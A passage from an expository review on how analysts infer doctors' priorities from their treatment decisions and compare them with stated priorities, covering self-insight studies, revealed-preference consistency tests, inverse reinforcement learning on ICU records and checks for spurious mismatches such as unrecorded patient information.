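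In another study, Harries asked 36 GPs to judge the risk of heart disease for 100 imaginary patients and how likely they would be to prescribe for each. The GPs agreed more about risk than about prescribing. They prescribed only for patients they considered high-risk, but smoking led some of them to withhold the drug even from high-risk patients. The separate risk judgments, similar to the separate questions about expectations that Manski proposed, rule out the explanation that these doctors thought the smokers were at low risk. They may still have believed that the drug would do smokers less good.

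The interviews in the original study concerned the imaginary patients that the doctors had just judged, so differences between paper cases and real practice can't explain the gap between ratings and weights. But the study therefore tested the doctors' knowledge of their own judgement, not how they prescribe for real patients. Judgements of imaginary and real patients may be close for some tasks. Harries cites a study in which rheumatologists' assessments of real patients correlated 0.9 on average with their assessments of the same patients on paper. For ear infections, another study found only moderate agreement between diagnoses in the clinic and on paper.

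### How much of the gap is real

Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that the regression and the doctor's description are both attempts to reconstruct how the doctor judged. A mismatch between them could come from a fault in either, so it does not necessarily show that the doctor lacks self-knowledge.

We may be misreading the significance tests. A weight that is not significant isn't necessarily zero, and many small influences would fall below the study's threshold of about 0.14. According to Harries, the doctors' estimated weights for family history averaged 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.07, which leaves about 0.07 for true differences between doctors. If the true weights follow a bell curve, roughly four doctors in five gave family history some positive weight. We would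 still expect only about seven of them to pass the significance test, and seven did.

Evans and colleagues suggest that the doctors knew these risk factors mattered but found it too complex to weigh so many at once. The figures fit that explanation, but they would also fit if most doctors considered family history and gave it very little weight. They therefore don't establish that 26 doctors ignored family history while claiming to use it.

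The remaining mismatch is in how much influence the cue had. Ratings from 0 to 10 and regression weights are in different units, so Harries converted each doctor's ratings into weights that would produce predictions with a standard deviation of 1, the same as the standardised decisions. The triangle remained, but most of the converted ratings were larger than the regression weights.

Part of that excess is an artefact of the conversion, which assumes that the doctor applies the policy with perfect consistency. With uncorrelated cues, the squares of the converted ratings add up to about 1, while the squares of the regression weights add up to about *R*², which averaged 0.42. Even a doctor with perfect self-knowledge would therefore appear to overstate the weight of every cue by about half.

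Ratios avoid this problem, because inconsistency shrinks all of a doctor's standardised weights in the same proportion. The median rating for family history was 78% of the median for cholesterol (7 versus 9), but its average regression weight was only 16% of cholesterol's. This comparison assumes that a rating of 7 means seven-ninths as much influence as a rating of 9, and a doctor may use the scale more loosely. But looser use doesn't easily explain why diabetes and family history had the same median rating and such different average weights.

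The ratings were still of some use. The average correlation between a doctor's ratings and regression weights was 0.66. When used as weights themselves, the ratings explained 21% of the variation in decisions, half as much as the regression did. The regression had an advantage because the analyst had fitted it to those same decisions. However, Harries cites other studies in which regression weights also predicted new decisions better than people's own descriptions did.

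### Recognising a policy and describing it

People may know their own policy without being able to describe it in numbers. Reilly and Doherty (1992) tested this in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* by having students judge possible room-mates and later pick out their own policies from a set that included other students'. The students succeeded far more often than they would have by guessing.

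Harries tried the same test on the Plymouth GPs about ten months after they had judged the patients. Each GP looked at 12 bar charts of regression weights, one of which was their own, and chose the three most likely to be theirs. Random guessing would include the right chart 25% of the time. For the cholesterol drug, 17 of 30 GPs (57%) included their own chart, and 12 of 30 (40%) did so for a task about preventing migraine.

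Recognising a chart of their own regression weights shows that doctors have some self-knowledge, but perhaps not much. A doctor who remembers being hard on smokers could pick the right chart from the smoking bar alone, without knowing how much family history had counted. Doctors who recognised their regression weights had not given significantly more accurate ratings than those who didn't. Doctors were about as good at recognising charts of their own ratings as charts of their regression weights, and 18 of 30 recognised their ratings for the cholesterol drug. If the regression had described a policy unfamiliar to the doctors, we would expect them to recognise their ratings much more easily than their regression weights.

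*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) suggests that doctors' self-insight is knowledge of how much attention they pay to each piece of information, or cue. In the experiment behind this idea, GPs judged patients whose details stayed hidden until the GP chose to see them. Harries's thesis reports that, for 19 doctors whose policies had changed little since the original task, their earlier ratings of the cues had an average correlation of 0.65 with how often they looked at each cue and 0.46 with how much it influenced their decisions.

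On this account, a doctor who says "I always consider family history" may be truthfully reporting that they check it for every patient, even though it seldom changes what they do. The results don't establish whether this account is correct, because being taught that a cue is important may lead doctors both to look at it and to rate it highly.

### Simple rules that resemble weighted sums

The regression assumes that doctors add up the cues, so that a high value on one can make up for a low value on another. They may instead go through a short series of questions and stop as soon as one of them settles the matter. (A later section discusses evidence that magistrates decide this way.)

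Consider an invented doctor with the following rule. If the patient opposes the drug, do not prescribe. If the patient is willing and has very high cholesterol, prescribe. If the patient is willing but has lower cholesterol, prescribe only if they have diabetes. Suppose the doctor sees equal numbers of all eight possible combinations of these three facts. Coding each fact as 1 if it is true and 0 if not, a regression on the decisions gives

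score = −0.25 + 0.75 × (willing) + 0.25 × (very high cholesterol) + 0.25 × (diabetes).

Every kind of patient the doctor treats scores at least 0.75, and no other patient scores above 0.5. A weighted sum with a cut-off of 0.6 therefore reproduces all the doctor's decisions, even though the doctor never calculates one. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use* notes that a linear model can predict a physician's judgements accurately without showing what the physician was thinking.

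The difference matters if we want to read the weights as priorities. In the weighted sum, a high enough cholesterol level could outweigh a patient's refusal, which the doctor's rule never allows. The weights also depend on the mix of patients. If three-quarters of the patients opposed the drug instead of half, the coefficient for cholesterol would fall from 0.25 to 0.125, because the doctor would consider cholesterol less often. A doctor who truthfully called cholesterol decisive could therefore appear to exaggerate its importance.

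Harries looked for this effect in the 36 GPs who had judged both risk and prescribing. Some had described such rules in their interviews. One would not prescribe if the patient opposed treatment, and others were very unlikely to prescribe at certain cholesterol levels, whatever else was true. Harries tested several models based on the doctors' comments, including one in which the influence of every other cue depended on the cholesterol level. For 12 doctors, that model fitted better than the ordinary weighted sum.

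At least one of the alternatives improved the fit for 21 of the 36 doctors. If simple rules were behind the apparent exaggeration, these doctors' ratings should have matched their regression weights less well than the other 15 doctors' ratings matched theirs, but the two groups did not differ significantly. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the groups were small and Harries tested only a few of the possible rules. None of the models was a sequence of questions like the invented doctor's.

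### Testing whether any objective fits

An analyst can check whether a person's choices are consistent with any objective at all before estimating that person's priorities. The test, called the generalised axiom of revealed preference, developed from Samuelson's requirement that choices should not contradict each other.

In *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, Li, Casalino and colleagues (2022) asked 284 American primary care doctors and cardiologists to make 50 choices each about how to divide money with an anonymous member of the public. The cost of giving varied from one choice to the next. A computer then picked one choice at random, and both people received the amounts chosen, up to $250 for the doctor.

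An invented pair of choices shows what the test detects:

- A doctor has $100, and each dollar given away costs $2. The doctor gives $40 and keeps $20, but could have given $20 and kept $60.
- The doctor has $50, and each dollar given away costs 50 cents. The doctor gives $20 and keeps $40, but could have given $40 and kept $30.

Under option A, the doctor keeps $20 and gives $40, and under option B, the doctor keeps $40 and gives $20. In the first case, the doctor prefers A to an option that is better than B. In the second, the doctor prefers B to an option that is better than A. No objective fits both choices if more money for either person counts as an improvement.

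Li and colleagues scored each doctor on an index of how far the budgets would have to shrink to remove such contradictions. A person with no contradictions scores 1, and the invented doctor would score 0.80. The real doctors had a mean score of 0.96 and a median of 0.998. The mean was 0.86 in a broad sample of American adults and 0.60 for simulated people who chose at random.

Having found the choices consistent, Li and colleagues estimated each doctor's priorities with the formula

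*u* = [α*s*^ρ + (1 − α)*o*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where *s* is the doctor's own money and *o* is the other person's. The weight α is 1 for someone completely selfish and ½ for someone who treats both people equally. The other parameter, ρ, describes how the person responds to the cost of giving. Someone with a positive ρ spends more of the budget on the other person when giving is cheap, which increases the total. Someone with a negative ρ spends more on them when giving is expensive, which keeps the two amounts closer together.

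Among the doctors, 32% weighted the other person's money at least as heavily as their own, compared with 15% to 17% in samples of the public, high earners with graduate degrees, and medical students. Li and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that this measure predicts how doctors treat patients. Passing the consistency test doesn't show that the fitted objective is the right one, because someone who makes the same mistake every time can also pass.

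Dividing money on a simple graph is also much easier than weighing 13 facts about a patient, and the Plymouth GPs were far less consistent. When Harries showed them the first 30 cholesterol cases again about ten months later, the average correlation between a doctor's old and new ratings was only 0.35, compared with 0.71 for the migraine task. Some doctors may have changed their policy in the meantime, and they seem to have been less settled in those first 30 cases than in the rest. Repeating some cases within a single session would help separate a change of policy from inconsistency.

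## Estimating priorities from treatment over time

The Plymouth GPs judged each imaginary patient once, and no decision affected the next. In intensive care, a doctor may adjust the same patient's drugs every hour, and each adjustment affects the patient's condition at the next decision. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring an objective from a record of such decisions. The objective is a *reward function*, a rule that scores the patient's condition and treatment at each step. The analyst looks for the rule that best explains the doctor's decisions.

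Engineers use IRL mainly to train robots and vehicles from human demonstrations. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that IRL is mathematically close to models that economists have used since the 1980s to study how people plan ahead. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Analysts of medical records have no equivalent of a road map, so they also have to estimate how each treatment changes a patient's condition.

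### Treatment as a sequence of decisions

Most IRL studies describe treatment as a Markov decision process, which has five parts. In an invented example, a patient has dangerously low blood pressure. Every hour, the doctor either waits or gives a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels.

| Part | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| State, *s* | The patient's condition at one step, as the data describe it | Pressure is low or normal |
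| Action, *a* | The treatment chosen at that step | Give the drug or wait |
| Transition, *p* | The chance of each next state after each action | Pressure is normal an hour later in 80% of cases with the drug and 30% without it |
| Reward, *r* | The score for one step | 1 for an hour at normal pressure, 0 for an hour at low pressure |
| Discount, *β* | How much a reward counts if it comes one step later | 0.9 |

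Suppose that once the pressure is normal it stays normal, and the doctor has nothing more to decide. Reaching that state is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10.

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the states it may lead to:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *β* Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′)

Here *s*′ is a possible next state, *V*(*s*′) is its value, and the sum covers all the possible next states. A doctor who always chose the action with the highest *Q* would treat identical patients identically, which real doctors don't do. The usual model therefore applies the logit formula from choice experiments to these values:

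π(*a* | *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/σ) / Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*′)/σ)

This "soft-optimal" rule gives the probability π of choosing action *a*, and the sum covers all the available actions *a*′. The noise level σ determines how closely choices follow value. When σ is near zero, the doctor almost always takes the best action, and when it is very large, the choice is almost random. The value of a state then satisfies the "soft Bellman equation":

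*V*(*s*) = σ log Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)/σ)

Each *Q* depends on the values of later states, so *V* appears on both sides of this equation. A computer can solve it by starting with a guess and recalculating until the values stop changing. In the example, a noise level of 0.364 makes the drug worth 8.80 and waiting worth 8.29, and the doctor gives the drug 80% of the time.

Economists usually attribute the other 20% to things the doctor can see and the analyst can't, which makes every choice the best one given what the doctor knows. An early version of IRL instead treated that 20% as error. The same records could therefore come from a doctor who makes well-founded exceptions or from one who makes mistakes.

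The standard economic model also assumes that the unseen factors are unrelated from one step to the next. A patient's unrecorded wish to avoid aggressive treatment would violate this assumption, because it would influence every decision during the stay. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and say researchers make it to keep computation manageable.

An analyst works backwards from the choices to the values. If a doctor picks A over B 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 and their natural logarithm is 1.39. The choice rule implies that

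*Q*(*s*, A) − *Q*(*s*, B) = 1.39σ

If we assume a noise level of 1, A is worth 1.39 more than B; if we assume 0.364, it is worth 0.50 more. We can't tell from the records which noise level is right, just as we can't tell strong preferences from consistent answers in a choice experiment. The difference in value also includes everything the doctor expects to happen later, so it doesn't show whether A is attractive in itself or because of what it leads to.

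### From patient records to a fitted reward

A typical analysis has six steps:

1. Divide each hospital stay into equal periods, and decide which measurements make up the state and which treatments count as actions.
2. Estimate the transitions from what happened to similar patients after each treatment.
3. Write the reward as a formula with unknown weights, such as θ₁ × (hours at normal pressure) − θ₂ × (dose), and choose a discount and a noise level.
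4. Guess the weights, solve the soft Bellman equation and calculate the probability of every decision in the records.
5. Adjust the weights to make those decisions more probable, and repeat until no further adjustment helps.
6. Test how well the fitted model predicts decisions for patients left out of the fitting.

When the reward is a weighted sum, the best fit in the fifth step gives simulated patients as much time at normal pressure and as much of the drug as the real patients had, after discounting. If the simulated doctors use more of the drug than the real doctors did, the analyst increases θ₂, the penalty on the dose.

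The second step can go badly wrong. Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, point out that very ill patients are more likely both to receive aggressive treatment and to do badly. A careless model would conclude that the treatment harms them, and any reward fitted on that basis would have to explain why doctors keep giving a harmful drug. Chang and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to patients who received a treatment that was unusual for their condition. The correction works only if the records contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. (The next section includes a method for measuring how much missing observations matter.)

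### Different objectives that produce the same treatment

Even perfect records would leave the reward uncertain. The table compares the reward in the blood pressure example with another that produces exactly the same decisions.

| | Reward based on the patient | Reward based on the drug |
|---|---|---|
| An hour at normal pressure | 1 | 0 |
| Waiting while pressure is low | 0 | 0 |
| Giving the drug while pressure is low | 0 | 1.22 |
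| Chance that the doctor gives the drug | 80% | 80% |
| Chance if the drug had no effect and the doctor knew it | 50% | 97% |

A doctor with the first reward cares only about blood pressure, while a doctor with the second cares only about giving the drug. If the real doctor says "I'm trying to get the pressure up", the statement fits the first reward and contradicts the second, although both rewards lead to the same decisions.

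The second reward comes from a general recipe called *potential-based shaping*. The analyst picks any number *h*(*s*) for each state and changes the reward to

*r*ₕ(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) + *β* Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *h*(*s*′) − *h*(*s*)

The table uses *h* = 10 for normal pressure and *h* = 7.297 for low pressure. The reward for giving the drug is then 0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 7.297) − 7.297 = 1.22.

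The change doesn't affect behaviour because whatever the formula adds for heading towards a state, it subtracts when the patient gets there. Only the first −*h*(*s*) is left, and it lowers the value of every action in that state equally. The differences between the actions' values therefore stay the same, and so do the probabilities of choosing them.

Rawat and Rust also describe a reward that fits any record perfectly. With a noise level of 1, the analyst sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the doctor takes it. The analyst then learns only that the doctor values their usual choices.

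The rewards in the table lead to different behaviour once the transitions change. If the drug had no effect, a doctor with the first reward would have no reason to prefer it, but a doctor with the second would still give it 97% of the time. A computer system trained on the wrong reward could match the doctor's decisions in the original hospital but overuse the drug if it stopped working.

### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

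Suppose a model has 200 patient states and 4 possible treatments. The records can provide at most 600 independent probabilities, three for each state, because the four treatment probabilities in a state must add up to 100%. But the model has 800 rewards to estimate, one for each treatment in each state, so the probabilities alone can't determine them. Rawat and Rust describe several ways to address this problem.

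One approach is to fix the reward for a single "anchor" action in every state. That leaves 600 unknown rewards, which the analyst can calculate if the transitions, discount and noise level are also known. In medicine, the obvious anchor is doing nothing, with a reward of 0. In the blood pressure example, this choice produces the reward based on the drug. The doctor does nothing once the pressure is normal, so the anchor gives a normal hour a reward of 0 when its true reward is 1. The reward is wrong but the model still fits the decisions perfectly, which Rawat and Rust warn can happen with a wrong anchor.

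Another way is to assume that the reward follows a formula with only a few unknown weights. This works if the formula can express what the doctor cares about, but a linear formula often can't.

Most methods also require specifying what the doctor believes each treatment will do. Economists commonly assume that these beliefs match the true probabilities, which is the assumption Manski criticised.

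More varied data can replace some assumptions. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two environments whose transitions differ enough is sufficient to work out their rewards, up to an added constant. Observing how often the invented doctor gave an ineffective drug would show whether the probability was nearer 50% or 97%. A doctor who moves between hospitals might provide a similar comparison, but only if the doctor's objective stays the same. The objective may change, since there is evidence that cardiologists who move adopt local habits.

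An analyst doesn't always need to know the exact reward. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions about new situations are the same for every reward that fits the data.

### Separating an objective from mistakes

All of this assumes that the doctor pursues the reward reasonably well, apart from random noise. But people also make systematic mistakes, and allowing for these creates a deeper problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the result of a reward and a "planner", which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases and limitations.

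They prove that any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and produce the observed behaviour whatever the person wanted. A doctor who usually raises patients' blood pressure might want to raise it and be good at doing so, want to lower it but consistently choose the wrong treatments, or have no goal and act from habit.

Observing the doctor in more hospitals can help with shaping, but it doesn't help here. Each explanation can predict the same behaviour everywhere.

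We might try to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. A program that describes a competent doctor who wants to help needs very little extra code to describe an incompetent one who wants to harm, because it can reverse both the goal and the way the planner responds to goals. The explanation based on habit may even be shorter than the sensible one, because it doesn't have to describe a goal and a set of biases separately.

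This part of the argument is less formal than the proof. Program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that what makes a language "reasonable" is an open question. The sensible explanation could be the shortest in a contrived language, but someone would have to design the language to favour it, which amounts to assuming the answer.

They conclude that the analyst needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply these. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is.

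In medicine, some of these assumptions are easy to accept, such as that intensive-care doctors are trying to help their patients rather than harm them. But this doesn't tell us whether a doctor who uses little vasopressor strongly wants to avoid its side effects or overestimates them. Asking the doctor could help, but if the analyst uses the answer to choose a reward, that reward can't then serve as an independent check on what the doctor said.

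### What clinical studies have recovered

Researchers have applied IRL mostly to intensive care, where staff record measurements and treatments frequently. The 2019 paper *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* is an early example. The three studies below, published between 2020 and 2024, used records from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. None compared the fitted reward with objectives stated by the clinicians who made the decisions.

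Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* (2020), came closest. They studied the treatment of low blood pressure in 16,502 patients, using half-hour steps and 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid doses. In their adversarial method, one part of the system generates treatment decisions and another is trained to distinguish them from the real ones. The reward comes from the second part.

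Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez interviewed intensive-care doctors and concluded that the doctors think in ranges, such as "acceptable" or "concerning" blood pressure. So they built a reward from low, medium and high ranges of five measurements, which gives 243 combinations. Predictions from this reward matched 64% of the clinicians' decisions, compared with 71% for a less interpretable reward and 74% for a model that simply imitated the clinicians.

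The fitted reward was low for patients with low blood pressure, little urine and a fast heartbeat. An intensive-care doctor who reviewed it agreed that higher blood pressure and urine output were the goals of treatment. The model's cutoff for low blood pressure, about 47, was lower than he expected, but he thought it might make sense because a doctor may act at 55 to keep a patient from reaching 47. Some of the middling scores made less sense to him. The model sometimes put creatinine, a sign of kidney function, ahead of blood pressure, although these treatments do little to change creatinine. The order of the middling scores also changed when the researchers ran the model again.

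This is weak evidence that stated and revealed objectives agree. One doctor gave his opinion after seeing the result, while the records combined the decisions of many clinicians. The reward also depended only on the patient's condition, so it could not directly represent a wish to keep doses low. Yet Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez use that wish as their example of something a doctor might forget to mention when asked about goals.

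According to Rawat and Rust, this kind of adversarial method is guaranteed to recover the true reward only when the result of every action is certain. Patients' responses to treatment are not that predictable.

Chang and colleagues studied low blood pressure in 9,404 intensive-care stays, divided into two-hour steps. Their reward scores the patient's likely condition after a treatment, because they think doctors choose treatments for their future results. They compared a linear reward, in which a higher measurement is always better or always worse, with a flexible one that gives each measurement its own curve.

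Both versions matched about 75% of the clinicians' decisions, but they implied very different goals. The flexible reward rose as average blood pressure increased above 65 and fell above 100, matching the normal range in a reward that clinicians had designed earlier. It also fell sharply when lactate, a sign that tissues may be short of oxygen, rose above 2. The linear reward increased with higher lactate, lower systolic blood pressure and deeper unconsciousness, all of which contradict the purpose of treatment. Chang and colleagues think a linear model compensates for its poor fit by reversing the signs of related measurements.

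Predictive accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the reward is right. The policy derived from the linear reward gave only fluids and no vasopressors, yet it was as accurate as the flexible version. Much of that accuracy may come from a part of the training that pushes the model to copy clinicians. When the researchers removed this part from the flexible version, its accuracy fell from 74.7% to 12.9%.

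The flexible reward had faults too. It scored a systolic pressure of around 200 highly, which Chang and colleagues dismiss as an artefact. They may well be right, but an analyst who treats agreement with guidelines as a sign of a good model might reject a model that correctly shows clinicians pursuing a different goal.

Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, tried to remove poor decisions before estimating the reward. They studied 4,488 patients with low blood pressure and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They first fitted a reward to all the records, then scored each patient's treatment by how far it fell short of the best treatment under that reward. In their main analysis, they discarded the worst-scoring half and fitted the reward again.

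For low blood pressure, the model's estimates suggested that following the consensus would benefit Black patients more than White patients. The difference was about 0.01, on a scale where the reward for a state runs from −1 to 1. For sepsis, the benefit did not differ significantly by race. Patients whose treatment the researchers discarded were no more or less likely to die in hospital than other patients, though Bovenzi and colleagues note that death is only one measure of outcome.

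This method can't distinguish an error from an exception justified by something missing from the records. The first reward also determines which decisions count as poor, so any fault in it can carry over to the second reward. After the pruning, sepsis patients in the 25 highest-scoring states were breathing pure oxygen on average, which is particularly hard to interpret as a goal because pure oxygen is normally given to people who are seriously ill.

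A related paper, *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (Jeong, Nayak and colleagues, 2024), proposes looking for differences in care between groups of sepsis patients by training a model on the treatment of one group and applying it to another. A gap between the model's choices and the second group's actual treatment would suggest that clinicians treat the groups differently, but it wouldn't show whether their goals for the groups differ.

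*Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* (2026), a simulation study, contrasts IRL with methods that start from explicit preferences. In one of these, software agents representing a doctor and a patient negotiate over cost, effectiveness and side effects. According to the study, IRL assumes that clinicians' behaviour reflects a coherent reward.

### Inferring beliefs when the objective is fixed

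Sometimes a decision-maker's objective is clearer than their beliefs. A professional tennis player wants to win the game, and Rawat and Rust describe a study that used that goal to infer what servers believe about where to aim. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) takes a similar approach in medicine. The analyst specifies what the clinician ought to value, then estimates which biases would explain why the clinician's decisions differ from that ideal.

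Their method can estimate three qualities. "Flexibility" is how readily a clinician departs from default behaviour to do what is best. "Optimism" is whether the clinician's beliefs about how the world works are biased in a hopeful direction. "Adaptivity" is how readily those beliefs change with new evidence.

In a simulation, a doctor repeatedly tests a patient who is equally likely to be ill or healthy. Each test is right 70% of the time and loses the doctor 1 point. A correct diagnosis earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 36. Two positive results make the probability of illness 84%, and a third raises it to 93%. An unbiased doctor waits for the third, but two kinds of biased doctor make a diagnosis after the second: one who is too optimistic and overreacts to the evidence, and one who evaluates the evidence correctly but needs less of it before deciding.

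Ordinary IRL couldn't tell these two doctors apart. The true ratio of the penalty for a wrong diagnosis to the reward for a correct one was −3.60, but IRL estimated −2.70 for the first doctor and −2.60 for the second, with margins of about 0.3. Both doctors seemed to care less about wrong diagnoses than they actually did. When Jarrett and colleagues fixed the true values and estimated the biases instead, they could tell the doctors apart.

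Jarrett and colleagues also applied the method to 1,737 people in a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease, to examine when clinicians ordered brain scans. On their scale, where 0 means neutral, clinicians' optimism was about 0.26 across all patients. It was below 0.002 for women, for people over 75 and for carriers of a gene variant linked to the disease. The researchers note that this fits medical knowledge about who is at risk.

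These estimates depend on values the investigators chose. They set the penalty for a scan at 1 and the reward for becoming more than 90% certain of the patient's condition at 2.5. If the clinicians' own penalty for a scan were higher, the same decisions would imply different biases. Jarrett and colleagues therefore present the results as a way of interpreting behaviour, not as a description of what happens in a clinician's head.

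An analyst could replace the investigators' values in the model with a clinician's own stated objective, then estimate how biased the clinician would have to be for that objective to explain their decisions. If the bias were implausibly large, the stated objective would probably be wrong or incomplete. If it were a modest overestimate of side effects, the analyst could check it by asking the clinician what side effects they expect.

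### Priorities that are ranked

In all the rewards so far, enough of one good thing can make up for too little of another. But some people rank their aims and consider the second only when the options are equal on the first. This is called a lexicographic ordering, after the way dictionaries sort words, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

Suppose a transplant committee puts need first and uses expected benefit only to break ties. It would give a liver to a patient with a need score of 31 who stands to gain one year of life, ahead of a patient with a score of 30 who would gain ten. A weighted sum can reproduce this decision only if one point of need outweighs nine years of life. Even then, it would get other decisions wrong when the difference in benefit was large enough. An analyst who fitted a weighted sum would wrongly report a rate at which the committee trades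 need against benefit.

*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) presents a method for estimating ranked objectives and applies it to liver transplants in the United States. The data include 4,070 patients, 3,942 available organs and about 2.45 million observations of how the system matched organs with patients. The researchers examined how the system ranked patients' need for a transplant against their expected benefit from it.

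The resulting priorities may not be those of any clinician, because the pattern of transplants reflects both an official rule and clinicians' judgements about when to depart from it. The allocation system offers livers according to a score of how ill each patient is, but the patient's clinicians can refuse an offer and wait for a more suitable organ. To compare clinicians' stated priorities with their decisions, an analyst would need to look at the refusals separately.

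## Checking whether an apparent mismatch is real

When a doctor's stated and revealed weights differ, the analyst still has to rule out explanations unrelated to the doctor's objective. The table lists five checks, starting with the two that need only data the analyst already has. The other three usually require new information about patients, doctors or hospitals.

| Check | How a false mismatch can arise | What the analyst can do |
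|---|---|---|
| Comparable scales | The two weights use different units or count different outcomes | Convert both to the same trade-off, such as strokes per bleed |
| Sampling error | There are too few answers or decisions | Put a margin of error on the difference |
| Unrecorded information | The doctor knew something that the data omit | Work out how much it would have to matter, then look for it |
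| Differences in skill | The doctor misread the case | Compare the errors of doctors who see similar patients |
| Unavailable options | The doctor could not choose what the analyst had in mind | Establish what was on offer for each patient |

### Scales and sampling error

Two weights may not be comparable even if both are in strokes per bleed. Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, studied blood thinners in the American veterans' health system. They audited records at one hospital and found that 40% of patients whose diagnosis codes indicated a current stroke had only had one in the past. An analyst who relied on those codes would misjudge how many strokes the drug prevents, and therefore the weight implied by every prescription. Abaluck and colleagues instead took their estimates of benefit from randomised trials.

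The researchers used machine learning to predict how much each patient would benefit, but the predictions exaggerated the differences between patients. When they tested the predictions on trials left out of the fitting, a predicted difference of 1 stroke per 100 patients corresponded to a real difference of about 0.52. Suppose a doctor becomes 4 percentage points more likely to prescribe a drug for each extra stroke per 100 patients it would really prevent. The doctor would seem to respond by only about 2 points when measured against the uncorrected predictions, and so to care half as much about strokes. The researchers therefore shrank the predictions before comparing them with physicians' decisions.

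Sampling error affects both weights. Suppose the invented doctor's estimated weight is 1 from a survey, with a standard error of 0.3, and 1.5 from prescriptions, with a standard error of 0.4. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. The difference is also 0.5, so it is far from significant. With the usual 5% test, an analyst who tests 100 doctors with no real mismatch should expect about five significant differences.

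Individual doctors often see too few patients with one condition for a precise estimate of their treatment rate. Abaluck and colleagues required each doctor to have at least 30 other patients with atrial fibrillation. With 30 patients, a doctor whose long-run treatment rate is 50% could easily show a rate between 32% and 68% by chance.

### Information the doctor had and the analyst lacks

The invented doctor refused to treat patient A, although the drug was expected to prevent 3 strokes and cause 2 bleeds per 100 patients. That refusal implied a weight of at least 1.5 rather than the stated 1. Now suppose patient A was visibly frail but nobody recorded it, and the drug would cause 4 bleeds per 100 patients this frail. The refusal then requires only that 3 ≤ 4*w*, so the lower limit falls to 0.75. Patient B was not frail, so the upper limit stays at 2.5. Both decisions now fit the stated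 weight of 1, so the mismatch disappears.

Calculating how much the missing fact would have to matter helps show whether it could explain the refusal. At a weight of 1, the refusal makes sense once the expected number of bleeds reaches 3 per 100 patients, so one extra bleed is enough. A history of falls might plausibly add one. If 20 extra bleeds had been needed, unrecorded frailty would be a poor explanation.

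Frailty can also reduce the benefit of treatment. Shah, van Walraven and colleagues say in *Overestimation of anticoagulant benefit in patients with atrial fibrillation* that guidelines do not allow for the chance that a patient will die of something else first. If the drug would prevent only 2 strokes per 100 patients like A, the refusal would fit a weight of 1 even if the number of bleeds stayed the same.

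An analyst and a doctor may estimate a patient's risk differently even when both have the same facts. Steinberg, Kim and colleagues (2014), in *Lack of Concordance between Empirical Scores and Physician Assessments*, found that physicians' assessments of stroke and bleeding risk in atrial fibrillation did not match the standard scores. An analyst who substitutes a score for the doctor's estimate may therefore be judging the decision against beliefs the doctor did not hold.

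### Physicians who cited a stroke-risk score

Abaluck and colleagues' research shows how hard it can be to rule out missing information. The 2022 version covers nearly 5,800 physicians and 113,000 patients with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, between 2002 and 2013. It concerns CHADS2, a stroke-risk score that gives patients one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for a previous stroke. Guidelines published in 2006 and 2008 recommended a blood thinner for patients who scored 2 or more. In practice this nearly always meant warfarin.

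The researchers searched physicians' notes for mentions of the score and classed a physician as "aware" of the guideline from the first mention. After that, physicians prescribed about 5 percentage points less often to patients with scores of 0 or 1, and slightly more often to those with higher scores. They still departed from the guideline in over 40% of cases.

Citing the score is only a proxy for a stated aim. A physician might mention it for one patient without intending to follow it for every patient, or might cite it and then explain why this patient is an exception. Abaluck and colleagues call "awareness" an imperfect shorthand. By 2013, nearly 70% of the physicians had mentioned the score at least once, but it appeared in their notes for only 17% of patients. The score predicts only strokes, so a physician who cites it has not said how much a bleed matters.

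To check whether the departures were justified, the researchers estimated the drug's effects from eight randomised trials. The predicted benefit ranged from about 3 strokes prevented per 100 patients a year, at the 10th percentile, to about 6 at the 90th. The researchers could not detect reliable differences between patients in how many bleeds the drug caused, so they assumed 1.8 per 100 for everyone.

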